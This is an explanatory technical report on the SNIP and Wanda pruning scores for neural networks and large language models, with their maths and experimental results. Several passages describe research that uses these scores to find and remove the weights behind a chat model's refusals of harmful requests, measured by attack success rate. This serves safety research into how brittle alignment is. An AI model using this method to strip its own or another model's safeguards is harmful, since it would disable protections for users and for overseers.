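# Wanda and SNIP: pruning scores for large language models and their use in locating safety behaviour

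## What is pruning, and what makes a weight important?

Pruning a neural network means removing some of its weights. A weight is one of the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and removing it means setting it to zero and leaving it there. Engineers have pruned networks since the late 1980s, mostly to make them smaller and cheaper to run. Every pruning method needs a score to rank the weights so that the least important are removed first, and researchers have disagreed for decades about what that score should measure.

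This report covers two such scores. SNIP, introduced by Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), estimates how much a network's error would change if a given weight were removed. Wanda, introduced by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, multiplies the size of a weight by the strength of the input it receives. Since 2024 researchers have also computed both scores on a chat model's refusals of harmful requests, to find out which weights those refusals depend on.

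### Layers, gradients and calibration text

A neural network is a stack of layers, and the kind that matters for pruning is the linear layer. It takes a list of numbers $x$, multiplies it by a matrix of weights $W$, and passes a new list $y$ to the next stage. The matrix has one row for each output and one column for each input, so the weight $W_{ij}$ connects input $j$ to output $i$:

$$y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j$$

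Some layers also add a constant to each output. The values that flow through the network are its activations. They depend on the input, but the weights stay fixed after training. A neuron is a whole row or column of the weight matrix. A typical layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has almost 17 million weights.

A large language model repeats the same block dozens of times. According to *Compression Trinity* (Mozaffari, 2026), each block has four linear layers in its attention part, which moves information between words, and typically three more in the part that processes each position separately. Sun and colleagues say these layers hold around 99% of a model's weights, and they prune only these layers.

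Training needs a measure of error, the loss: a single number that grows as the network's predictions move away from the right answers. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that really came next, averaged over the text. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is the slope, or how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Where the slope is positive, training lowers the weight a little. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the slopes for all weights together in one backward pass through the network. For a linear layer the result has a simple form:

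$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \sum_t \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_{i,t}}\; x_{j,t}$$

Here $t$ runs over the tokens. The gradient is the sum over tokens of the loss's sensitivity to output $i$ times the activation at input $j$. It therefore includes both the input activation that Wanda uses and the effect of output $i$ on the loss, which Wanda leaves out.

Activations and gradients can only be computed for a particular input, so a pruning method that uses them needs some text to run through the model. This text is called the calibration set and is usually small. Sun and colleagues used 128 sequences from C4, a large collection of web pages.

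The choice of calibration text matters more than researchers long assumed. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, removed 60% of the weights of LLaMA-3.1-8B with SparseGPT, a method that also adjusts the surviving weights. When they calibrated with C4, the pruned model kept 60.7% of its original score on general language tasks but only 0.4% of its score on coding. An equal mixture of general, commonsense, code and mathematics text, no larger in total, raised the coding figure to 52.3%. Average accuracy on commonsense questions varied by only 2.85 points across four calibration strategies, so anyone who looked only at that measure would have concluded that the choice hardly mattered. This sensitivity is a nuisance for compression but useful for finding the weights behind one behaviour, because different text produces a different ranking of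 the weights.

### Why prune, and in what pattern?

Pruning was first used to help networks do better on new data. A network with too many weights for its training data fits random quirks in that data, and removing some weights can help. By 2015, when Han, Tran and colleagues published *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, the motive was to reduce the demands on hardware. Fetching a 32-bit number from main memory takes about 640 picojoules on the chips they considered, while adding two such numbers takes 0.9. A network with a billion weights, run twenty times a second, would draw 12.8 watts for memory access alone, far too much for a phone. Their method cut AlexNet, an image classifier, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million with no loss of accuracy.

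Sparsity is the share of weights that pruning has set to zero. At a given sparsity, the pattern of the zeros strongly affects the model's ability and speed. Unstructured pruning allows zeros anywhere, which does the least damage to the model, but graphics processors work on large regular blocks of data and gain little speed from scattered zeros. Structured pruning removes whole rows, columns or larger units. This leaves a smaller ordinary matrix that runs fast, but the model often loses more of its ability.

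N:M sparsity is a compromise between accuracy and speed in which at most N of every M consecutive weights may be nonzero. In the common 2:4 pattern, the processor stores the two remaining weights in each group of four along with their positions, and skips the multiplications by zero. *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports a nearly twofold speedup on large matrix multiplications with NVIDIA hardware built for the pattern. But the restriction lowers accuracy more than unrestricted pruning does. When Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of LLaMA-2-7B with Wanda, mean accuracy on seven tasks fell from 59.7% to 56.2% when the zeros could fall anywhere, and to 48.8% under the 2:4 rule.

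Quantization, which stores every weight with fewer bits, is a strong competitor to pruning. In Mozaffari's comparison on the same model, 4-bit quantization made the weights four times smaller and lowered accuracy by one point, while the best 2:4 method halved their size and lowered accuracy by six points. Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* that sparsity was still largely unused in production systems. They blame the complexity of the field and the industry's race for accuracy, but quantization's advantage may also be part of the reason. None of this matters to researchers who remove weights to see what breaks. They don't need speed, and unstructured pruning gives them the finest choice of what to remove.

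Pruning methods also differ in schedule. Han and colleagues trained a network, then repeatedly removed the smallest weights and retrained the rest. Pruning AlexNet once could shrink it by a factor of five without loss of accuracy, and pruning it repeatedly could shrink it by a factor of nine. Retraining took 173 hours, compared with 75 for the original training. Few groups have the compute to do this with a modern language model, so one-shot pruning has become attractive. It scores all the weights and removes the chosen ones in a single pass, with no retraining afterwards.

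The weakness of one-shot pruning is that every score describes the network before anything was removed. In *From Local to Global*, Wang, Diao and colleagues (2025) removed whole attention heads and channels from Llama-2-7B according to a loss-based score. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, for which lower is better. With 20% removed in one shot, the loss-based score gave a perplexity of 17.9, compared with 22.7 for a structured version of Wanda. With 50% removed, the loss-based score gave 159.5 and Wanda 81.5. Splitting the 50% cut into 32 steps, with fresh scores at each step and no retraining, lowered the loss-based result from 159.5 to about 67. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) cites a comparison on vision models and a small language model in which one-shot pruning did better at low pruning ratios and iterative pruning did better at high ones.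 One-shot scores are therefore most reliable when used to remove a small part of the network.

### Two meanings of "important"

A weight can be important because removing it changes the output of its own layer, or because removing it changes the final loss. These are different properties, and the distinction matters throughout this report.

Let $M$ be a mask, a matrix of ones and zeros that marks which weights survive, let $\odot$ stand for entry-by-entry multiplication, and let $X$ hold the layer's inputs over the calibration set. In the form that Wang and colleagues give, the output-based view tries to keep this quantity small for each layer separately:

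$$\lVert WX - (M \odot W)X \rVert_2^2$$

The loss-based view compares the whole network before and after:

$$\lvert L(W) - L(M \odot W) \rvert$$

Removing a weight can change its layer's output a lot without affecting the loss, if later layers don't use that output. A small change in output can also affect the loss substantially if later layers amplify it. The output-based measure takes less compute because it needs only a forward pass. The loss-based measure also needs a target and a backward pass, but it captures the weight's effect on something the researcher chose, such as the probability of a particular reply.

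Wang and colleagues think an output-based score such as Wanda's misses a lot when the aim is to preserve a specific ability. They pruned 40% of Llama-2-13B with the structured version of Wanda and found that calibrating on samples from the test task instead of C4 raised accuracy on that task only from 58.2% to 59.1%. Xu and colleagues found a much larger effect with ordinary Wanda at 60% sparsity on Qwen2.5-7B, where a calibration mixture rich in code raised the retained coding score from 8.7% to 47.4%. The experiments are not directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues removed whole heads and channels while Xu and colleagues removed single weights. But the second result shows that an output-based score clearly does respond to the calibration text when single weights are pruned.

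### Magnitude, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon

The oldest score is the size of the weight, $|W_{ij}|$. Magnitude pruning needs no data and almost no computation. It worked well on small networks with retraining, but it works poorly on large language models. At 50% sparsity on LLaMA-7B, Sun and colleagues found that mean accuracy fell from 60.0% to 46.9% with magnitude pruning and to 54.2% with Wanda. Because the score doesn't depend on any input, it ranks the weights identically for arithmetic, French and refusals, so it can't identify which weights matter for a particular behaviour.

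In 1989 Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, set out to replace the assumption that small means unimportant. They defined the saliency of a weight as the change in the training objective that its deletion causes. Deleting each weight in turn and measuring the result would take far too long, so they approximated the change with a Taylor series, which predicts a function near a point from its slopes and curvatures there. If each weight $w_i$ changes by $\delta w_i$, then

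$$\delta L \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta w_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta w_i^2 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} h_{ij}\,\delta w_i\,\delta w_j$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient and the $h$ terms are second derivatives, the entries of a table called the Hessian. Deletion means $\delta w_i = -w_i$.

Le Cun and colleagues dropped the first sum, which is the first-order term, because they pruned only after training had converged, when the network sits at a minimum of the loss and every slope is zero. They also dropped the third sum, assuming that the effects of separate deletions add up. This leaves the saliency $\frac{1}{2}h_{kk}w_k^2$. A weight of 0.1 with curvature 200 has a saliency of 1, and a weight of 1 with curvature 0.5 has a saliency of 0.25, so the larger weight is pruned first.

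On a digit-recognition network with 2,578 adjustable weights, deleting weights by this ranking raised the error much less than deleting them by magnitude. The predicted increase matched the real one up to about 800 deletions, roughly 30% of the total. Beyond that, the neglected terms made the prediction inaccurate.

The argument for dropping the first-order term does not always hold, which is important for SNIP. The gradient is zero only for the loss that training minimised, and only if training reached the minimum. If the loss is measured on other text, such as a set of refusals, the gradient is generally not zero. The first-order term is then informative, and it takes much less computation than curvature.

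Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, presented Optimal Brain Surgeon (1993) as a correction to the other simplification. In every problem they examined, the cross terms $h_{ij}$ were too large to ignore. Their method keeps the full Hessian $H$ and scores a weight by

$$\frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}$$

Optimal Brain Surgeon scores a weight by how much the loss increases when that weight is deleted and the remaining weights are adjusted to compensate as fully as possible. The method also computes those adjustments. On a nine-weight network for the XOR function (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), magnitude, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each selected a different weight to delete. Only the network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon could still compute XOR, and retraining could not repair the other two.

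The Hessian is too large to use directly because it has one entry for every pair of weights, or about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries for a model with 7 billion weights. Wanda and SparseGPT avoid this problem by working on one layer's output at a time, and SNIP avoids it by using only first derivatives.

### Refusal, attack success rate and utility

After its first round of training, a language model continues whatever text it receives, including a request for help with a crime. Developers therefore train chat models further, on examples of good replies and on judgements about which of two replies is better. Part of this material pairs harmful requests with refusals. The extra training changes the values of existing weights and usually adds no separate safety component, so researchers have to work out which parts of the network produce refusals.

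The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Researchers identify refusals using either a list of typical refusal phrases or a second model, and the two methods can give different results. If a model is so damaged that it produces gibberish, the phrase-list method counts each output as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrase.

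Researchers therefore also report utility, the model's general ability, which they measure by perplexity and by benchmarks of the kind that Sun and colleagues used. Removing weights that specifically serve safety should raise the attack success rate and leave utility roughly unchanged. The benchmarks have to be broad, because a narrow set can miss the loss of an ability. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, the commonsense average was nearly the same for a model that could still write some code and one that had almost entirely lost the ability.

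## How does SNIP score a weight?

Like Optimal Brain Damage, SNIP estimates how much the loss would change if a weight were removed. Lee and colleagues use only first derivatives, so they can score every weight in a network at once with little computation. They designed the score for untrained networks, which explains several of its features, including some that fit poorly with its later use on chat models.

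### From a switch to a formula

Lee and colleagues attach a switch $c_j$ to every weight $w_j$, so that the network computes with $c_j w_j$ instead of $w_j$. A switch at 1 leaves the weight as it is, and a switch at 0 removes it. The effect of weight $j$ on the loss, measured on data $D$, is then

$$\Delta L_j = L(\mathbf{1} \odot w;\, D) - L((\mathbf{1} - e_j) \odot w;\, D)$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones and $e_j$ is a list with a one at position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The first term is the loss of the full network and the second is the loss without weight $j$. Measuring this exactly would take a forward pass for every weight, or about 267,000 passes for a small digit classifier.

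To avoid this, they let the switch take any value between 0 and 1, and ask how fast the loss changes as the switch moves away from 1. That rate is a derivative:

$$g_j = \left.\frac{\partial L(c \odot w;\, D)}{\partial c_j}\right|_{c=\mathbf{1}} = w_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}$$

The second form follows from the chain rule, as *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) explains. The switch enters the network only through the product $c_j w_j$, so a small change in the switch changes the effective weight by $w_j$ times as much. If a weight is 0.5 and the loss has a slope of −0.2 with respect to it, then $g_j = -0.1$, and removing the weight should raise the loss by about 0.1. A weight of 0.01 with a slope of 5 gets only $g_j = 0.05$, because removing it changes the effective weight so little.

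Apart from its sign, this estimate is the first-order term that Le Cun and colleagues dropped from their Taylor expansion. It extends the slope at $c_j = 1$ in a straight line to $c_j = 0$ and ignores any curvature, so it is good for small weights but can be poor for large ones. It also assumes that all the other weights stay unchanged.

The final score is the size of the derivative, divided by the total over all $m$ weights:

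$$s_j = \frac{|g_j|}{\sum_{k=1}^{m} |g_k|}$$

The division makes the scores add up to one without changing their order. Lee and colleagues then keep the $\kappa$ highest-scoring weights and set the rest to zero. They rank all the network's weights together, so a weight in the first layer is compared with weights in the last. Scoring takes one forward and one backward pass, and in their experiments a single batch of 100 or 128 training images was enough.

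### Why score an untrained network, and why drop the sign?

SNIP prunes before training to avoid the repeated training that methods like Han and colleagues' require. If engineers could find the unimportant weights at the start, they would only have to train the small network. Scores based on magnitude or curvature seemed unsuitable because both depend on the scale of the weights, which at the start reflects only how the engineer drew the random numbers. Lee and colleagues hoped that a score based on the data and the loss would reflect the task even when the weights were random.

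SNIP's score still depends somewhat on the random initial weights. If they are too large, the activations saturate and the gradients become uninformative. Variance scaling, a standard initialization method, addresses this by adjusting the spread of the weights to the size of each layer, so that signals keep roughly the same strength through the network. It made almost no difference on simple digit classifiers. But a pruned GRU, a recurrent network that read the digits row by row, had an error of 1.8% with variance scaling and about 47% without it.

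Mozer and Smolensky (1989) and Karnin (1990) proposed first-order scores that kept the sign, to find what could be removed with the least harm to the network. Lee and colleagues discarded the sign because a weight that raises the loss in an untrained network may be useful after training. They wanted to keep any weight with a strong influence on the loss, in either direction, "to allow learning" on it.

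This argument works only if the model is trained after pruning. In a finished chat model, one weight may make a refusal more likely and another less likely, yet the unsigned score can rank them equally. Some later researchers have therefore returned to the signed product.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Lee and colleagues used SNIP to prune two small classifiers trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. LeNet-300-100 had an error of 1.7% before pruning, 1.6% with 95% of its weights removed and 2.4% with 98% removed. LeNet-5-Caffe had an error of 0.9% before pruning, 0.8% with 98% removed and 1.1% with 99% removed. Optimal Brain Damage, which needs a trained network and many rounds of pruning, had errors of 2.0% on LeNet-300-100 and 2.7% on LeNet-5-Caffe with 92% removed. Some other methods that prune trained networks did slightly better than SNIP at the highest sparsities.

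CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, is a harder test. The reported losses in accuracy there were also tiny, and on two networks the error fell. But when Frankle and colleagues repeated the experiments, their unpruned networks were clearly more accurate than the original ones, and pruning reduced accuracy more.

| Network | Weights removed | Error before and after, Lee and colleagues | Error before and after, Frankle and colleagues |
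|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-like | 97% | 8.3% → 8.0% | 6.4% → 7.9% |
| VGG-D | 95% | 6.8% → 7.1% | 6.5% → 7.7% |
| WRN-16-8 | 95% | 6.2% → 6.6% | 4.8% → 6.6% |
| WRN-16-10 | 95% | 5.9% → 6.4% | 4.6% → 6.1% |
| WRN-22-8 | 95% | 6.1% → 5.9% | 4.4% → 5.7% |

The two groups report very similar accuracy for the pruned networks but different accuracy for the unpruned ones. Frankle and colleagues think the original unpruned networks were poorly tuned. By their figures, removing 95% or more of the weights lowers accuracy by between one and two percentage points, which is still a good result for a method that takes one backward pass.

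### Do the kept weights fit the task?

Lee and colleagues also checked whether SNIP kept the right weights. They computed the scores on 100 images of a single digit and pruned LeNet-300-100, whose first layer connects each of an image's 784 pixels to 300 outputs. They then calculated the share of each pixel's 300 weights that survived. Plotted as an image, these shares form a recognisable picture of the digit. Photographs of clothing produced the silhouette of the garment, and a single image of an 8 produced that 8.

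The SNIP paper concluded that the weights left after pruning receive the most discriminative part of the input. This is an early example of using the score to measure relevance, by changing the data and seeing which weights move up the ranking. Safety researchers later applied the same method to refusals instead of digits.

The pictures are weaker evidence than they seem, because a weight's gradient contains the input activation as a factor. A pixel whose value is always near zero therefore gives all its weights low scores, whether or not it helps to classify the image. Lee and colleagues tested for something like this by swapping dark and bright regions, and the pictures stayed the same. This test would settle the matter if the network received raw pixel values, but engineers commonly subtract the average first. The swap then reverses the sign of each value without changing its size, so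 the absolute scores should hardly change.

In another test, they removed 99% of LeNet-5-Caffe's weights and trained the rest on randomly shuffled labels. The full network could memorise the random labels but the pruned one could not, although it learned the true labels well. They took this as support for the score, but also offered the simpler explanation that some 4,300 weights are too few to memorise random labels. In further runs, the network fitted the random labels better as they kept more weights, which supports the simpler explanation.

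### Layer collapse

*Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka et al., 2020) studies a failure called layer collapse. At high sparsity, SNIP can remove every weight in one layer even though it could have removed weights from other layers instead. No signal can then pass through that layer, so the network can't learn.

The cause lies in the arithmetic of the score. Take the signed product of weight and gradient and add it up over a whole layer. For one example, and leaving out the added constants, the gradient formula for a linear layer gives

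$$\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i} \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j = \sum_i y_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}$$

The right-hand side depends only on the layer's outputs. An activation function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and keeps positive ones, passes this total to the next layer unchanged. In a simple network, every layer therefore has the same total score. A layer with a million weights has one hundredth the average score of a layer with ten thousand, so with a single cut-off for the whole network, the large layer is the first to lose all its weights. The law is exact for the signed product, and Tanaka and colleagues found that SNIP's absolute scores follow it closely in practice.

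The resulting drop in accuracy is sudden. Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, pruned VGG19 with SNIP and trained it on CIFAR-100, a version of the photograph task with a hundred classes. Accuracy was 71.8% with 95% of the weights removed and 10.8% with 98% removed. Recomputing the scores several times during pruning delays the collapse, because the remaining weights in a shrinking layer get higher scores, but Tanaka and colleagues found that the collapse still happens eventually. Their method, SynFlow, uses a hundred such rounds and a score that requires no data. It did better than SNIP when more than about 97% of the weights were removed, but SNIP sometimes did better when fewer were removed.

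Scores from layers of different sizes are not directly comparable, which matters for later work on language models. Ranking weights only against others in the same row or matrix avoids this problem. The exact law does not cover attention or the smooth activation functions that most current language models use, so the size of the effect there has to be measured.

### Shuffling the kept weights

SynFlow could compete with SNIP without using any data, which suggested that SNIP was getting little from its data. Two groups independently tested this. Su and colleagues computed SNIP scores on CIFAR-10 images with scrambled pixels and random labels, then trained the pruned network on the real images. In a second test, they used SNIP scores from the real data only to set how many weights each layer kept, and chose which weights to keep at random. Accuracy did not drop in either test.

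If only the number of weights kept in each layer matters, there is no need to score individual weights. Su and colleagues therefore used a simple rule that keeps a smaller share of the weights in deeper layers, and chose which weights to keep at random. With 95% of the weights removed from ResNet32 on CIFAR-10, random selection reached 91.6% accuracy and SNIP reached 91.2%. With 98% removed on CIFAR-100, random selection reached 60.1% and SNIP reached 48.0%. SNIP was slightly more accurate in a few other settings.

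Frankle and colleagues found the same on three image classifiers and, in more limited tests, on a larger one trained on ImageNet. They could shuffle SNIP's choices within each layer, or draw new random values for the surviving weights, without losing accuracy. They lost accuracy when they inverted the ranking and removed the highest-scoring weights. Inverting the ranking also changes how many weights each layer loses, so both findings are compatible with a score that is useful only for setting the share of weights to remove from each layer. Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, add that shuffling the choices or redrawing the values barely changes the distribution of the surviving weights' values.

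In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, each first-layer weight applies to every position in the image. In LeNet-300-100, each first-layer weight belongs to one pixel, and Frankle and colleagues included this network to see whether shuffling would do more damage there. Shuffling did more damage only at the higher sparsities. At lower ones, the weights that drew the outline of a digit could be replaced with randomly chosen ones without hurting performance.

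SNIP is still useful before training. On ResNet-18 with a reduced version of ImageNet, it could remove 89.3% of the weights without loss of accuracy, compared with 20% for uniform random pruning. But magnitude pruning after training could remove 96.5%.

According to *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026), the basic limit on choosing individual weights before training is that no score computed then can account for how their importance changes during training. Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, make a related argument with information theory. If the choices of which weights to keep depend on the data, they act as additional parameters, so a sparse network chosen after training has a larger effective size than its count of nonzero weights. A pattern chosen before training contains little information about the data, so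 it adds little to the network's effective size. Their theorem covers networks that fit their training data more closely than the noise in it would justify, and they argue, without proving it, that patterns found by training contain more information.

The limit may come from the scores more than from early pruning itself. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) uses a search instead of a formula to choose the pruning pattern. On CIFAR-10, the resulting networks clearly outperformed shuffled versions of themselves, especially at high sparsity. So the choice of which weights to keep can matter early on, but a single gradient at a random starting point is a poor guide for making it.

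### What changes after training

SNIP was designed to score weights before training, but a safety researcher who uses it on a finished chat model is scoring weights that are already trained. Frankle and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the scores are more informative after some training. They trained networks for a while, pruned them with SNIP, and then trained them again for the full schedule. The later they pruned, the higher the final accuracy was, and the more it dropped when they shuffled which weights were pruned within each layer. With random pruning the timing made no difference, so the gain came from the score and not just from the extra training.

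But the effect varied between networks. With pruning at the very end of training, shuffling damaged ResNet-18 substantially and ResNet-20 slightly, while the shuffled VGG-16 did about as well as the original. These results show that SNIP can pick out individual weights in a trained network, but not that it always will.

The experiments also test something different from the safety studies. A network can recover from a bad choice of weights during retraining, so its accuracy afterwards shows whether the remaining structure can learn. Researchers who remove weights from a chat model usually don't retrain it, because they want to know what the existing weights do. Without retraining, a shuffled selection might well perform much worse. The obvious control is to remove the same number of weights from each layer at random and compare the results.

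Recent theory helps to explain why training matters so much. Pham, Ta and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Pruning at Initialisation through the lens of Graphon Limit*, analyse a network with one hidden layer and random initial weights. For a single example, the SNIP score of the weight from input $j$ to hidden neuron $i$ is proportional to a product of three factors:

$$S_{ij} \;\propto\; |x_j| \cdot |a_i\,\sigma'(h_i)| \cdot |W_{ij}|$$

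The first factor is the strength of the input. The second measures how strongly neuron $i$ affects the output, where $a_i$ is the neuron's output weight and $\sigma'(h_i)$ is the slope of its activation function. The third is the size of the weight, which is random before training. SNIP thus favours strong inputs and influential neurons, but the choice among their individual connections depends on the random initial weights.

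Pham and colleagues prove that as the network gets wider, the pattern of surviving weights approaches a fixed limit called a graphon, a function that gives the probability that a connection survives between each kind of input and each kind of neuron. This probability is the same for every connection under magnitude and random pruning, but under SNIP it is higher where inputs are strong and neurons are influential. In simulations that kept 20% of the weights, the average pattern at a width of 2,000 was visually indistinguishable from the predicted one.

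This refines the conclusion from the shuffling tests, because SNIP selects inputs and neurons as well as setting the share of weights kept in each layer. Shuffling a whole layer destroys that selection. Shuffling should therefore hurt performance where some inputs are much more informative than others and few connections remain, which fits the result for LeNet-300-100. Pham and colleagues also find that SNIP does better than random pruning on their theoretical measure of how hard the task is to learn when 20% or 40% of the weights remain, and that the gap almost closes at 70%. In a trained network the third factor is no longer random, because training has set each weight to a particular value, so the main reason for distrusting individual scores disappears. However, the analysis does not show that the scores become accurate, and it covers a far simpler network than a language model.

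### The version for language models

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, adapted SNIP to trained chat models. Each item $x$ in their calibration set is a prompt with a response, and the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the response:

$$L(x) = -\log p(x_{\text{response}} \mid x_{\text{prompt}})$$

The model reads the prompt, but the loss is computed only on the reply's tokens. The score therefore estimates how much the probability of this reply would change if the weight were removed. A score of 0.1 on one example means that removing the weight should change the reply's probability by roughly 10%, up or down. When the replies are refusals, a high score marks a weight that the wording of those refusals depends on.

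They also changed the order of two operations. In the original method, the loss is an average over the batch, so the gradients of the different examples are added together before the absolute value is taken. Wei and colleagues take the absolute value for each example first and average afterwards:

$$\text{original: } \left| W_{ij} \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial W_{ij}} \right| \qquad\quad \text{adapted: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \left| W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial W_{ij}} \right|$$

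The two versions can differ greatly, because a weight that makes one reply more likely and another less likely has gradients of opposite sign, which cancel in the original version. The idea of taking the absolute value for each example comes from *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), a study of which attention heads a language model can do without. It found the absolute value "crucial" for preventing strongly positive and strongly negative examples from cancelling each other. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) justifies the method mathematically, also for attention heads, by showing that the sum of the per-example scores bounds the first-order part of the increase in loss when several heads are removed.

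Cancellation is a particular danger in trained models, because the average gradient is close to zero on text like the training data. A ranking by the original score on such text would be mostly noise. The same problem arises with text the model wrote itself, because the gradient of the log-likelihood has an expected value of zero when replies are random samples from the model. Wei and colleagues used replies written by Llama-2-7B-chat, one of the models they studied, and kept only the refusals. Because of this selection, the average gradient need not be zero, but a score based on it would still discard much of the signal.

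The change has drawbacks. It requires a separate gradient for every example, whereas the original needs only one for the whole batch. A weight that makes half the replies more likely and the other half less likely can now score as high as one that makes every refusal more likely. Some cancellation also remains, because the loss of a single reply is a sum over its tokens, and a weight can lower the loss on some tokens while raising it on others.

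Wei and colleagues rank each weight against the others in its row, as Sun and colleagues do for Wanda, rather than across the whole network. This removes the bias against large layers that causes layer collapse. But the top 1% then contains the same share of every row, so you can't tell from that list alone whether refusals depend more on some layers than on others.

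## How does Wanda score a weight?

Wanda scores a weight by multiplying the weight's size by the strength of its input. It doesn't need a loss or a backward pass. Sun and colleagues designed it for large language models that have finished training.

### Where magnitude pruning fails

Magnitude pruning can remove half the weights of a small image classifier with very little loss of accuracy. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) reports results for the same method on OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights. The model tolerated losing about 10% of its weights, but its performance collapsed when more than 30% were removed. With half removed, its mean accuracy on five tasks fell from 70.3% to 31.1%, which is close to guessing. Sun and colleagues tested the smaller OPT-13B and measured a perplexity of 10.1 before pruning, 14.5 with 10% of its weights removed and about 9,000 with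 20% removed.

Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to uneven inputs. A weight's size is a fair measure of its effect only if all the inputs to its layer have similar sizes, and in large language models they do not. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, discovered how uneven the inputs are while trying to store models in 8-bit numbers. They counted a feature, meaning a fixed position in a model's lists of activations, as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at least 6% of the token positions. In models with about 6.7 billion weights, a single text sequence produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in six features. Setting those six features to zero raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, while removing six random features raised it by about 0.1%.

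A layer with two inputs shows why this defeats magnitude pruning. Its output is

$$y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

Suppose that $w_1 = 0.1$ and $w_2 = 0.5$, and that the first input is an outlier, with $x_1 = 100$ and $x_2 = 1$. Magnitude pruning removes $w_1$ because it is smaller, which changes the output by 10. Removing $w_2$ would change it by only 0.5. Sun and colleagues describe outliers as about 100 times larger than typical values, while Dettmers and colleagues report up to 20 times. Even at a ratio of 20, removing $w_1$ would change the output by 2, so $w_2$ would still be the better weight to remove.

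Extreme outliers probably don't fully explain why magnitude pruning fails. Dettmers and colleagues found that they spread to every layer only once models reach around 6.7 billion weights, yet magnitude pruning also badly damages much smaller models. When Frantar and Alistarh removed half the weights of OPT-125M this way, its perplexity rose from 27.7 to 193. With Wanda, the same model's perplexity was 39.0, so correcting for input size seems to help even when inputs differ less in size.

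### An exact measure of one removal

For the weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$, the Wanda score is

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2, \qquad \lVert X_j \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_t x_{j,t}^2}$$

The second factor is the L2 norm of input $j$, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values over every token in the calibration set. In the two-input example, the scores are 10 and 0.5, so Wanda removes $w_2$.

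The score equals the change in the layer's output when that one weight disappears. Without $W_{ij}$, output $i$ changes by $W_{ij}x_{j,t}$ at token $t$, and no other output changes. The squared change over all tokens is therefore

$$\sum_t (W_{ij}\,x_{j,t})^2 = W_{ij}^2\,\lVert X_j \rVert_2^2 = S_{ij}^2$$

Ilin and Richtárik (2026) point out in *QK-Wanda* that this is an identity. Wanda therefore avoids the error in SNIP's linear approximation, which can be far off for large weights. The identity also gives a reason for using the L2 norm, which follows from measuring output error in squares. Sun and colleagues found that this norm worked better than others and suggested that it might be smoother.

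The exactness ends when a second weight goes. If a method removes the weights on inputs $j$ and $k$ from the same row, the squared change is

$$S_{ij}^2 + S_{ik}^2 + 2\,W_{ij}W_{ik}\sum_t x_{j,t}\,x_{k,t}$$

Wanda ignores the last term. Suppose two inputs always have the same value. If their weights in one row are 1 and −1, their contributions cancel, so removing both weights changes nothing, even though each may have a high score. If both weights are 1, removing both causes four times the squared error of removing one, but the sum of their squared scores is only twice as large as one squared score. Weights in different rows don't interact this way because they feed different outputs.

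### From SparseGPT to Wanda

SparseGPT keeps the interactions. Frantar and Alistarh apply Optimal Brain Surgeon to one layer at a time and try to preserve that layer's output instead of the training loss. The Hessian then becomes manageable. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, it is proportional to $XX^\top$, a matrix with about 17 million entries that all the rows share. The squared output error is a quadratic function of the weights, so the formulas of Hassibi and Stork hold exactly for one deletion. Removing $W_{ij}$ and adjusting the rest of its row as well as possible costs

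$$\varepsilon_{ij} = \frac{W_{ij}^2}{[(XX^\top)^{-1}]_{jj}}$$

Different rows lose different weights, so each row would need its own matrix inverse. Frantar and Alistarh avoid this by working through the columns from left to right and adjusting only the weights further to the right, which lets all rows use the same sequence of inverses. The method chooses the weights to remove in blocks of 128 columns, so later choices take earlier adjustments into account. It pruned OPT-175B in about four hours on one GPU. Mean accuracy was 70.5% with half the weights removed and 70.3% for the full model.

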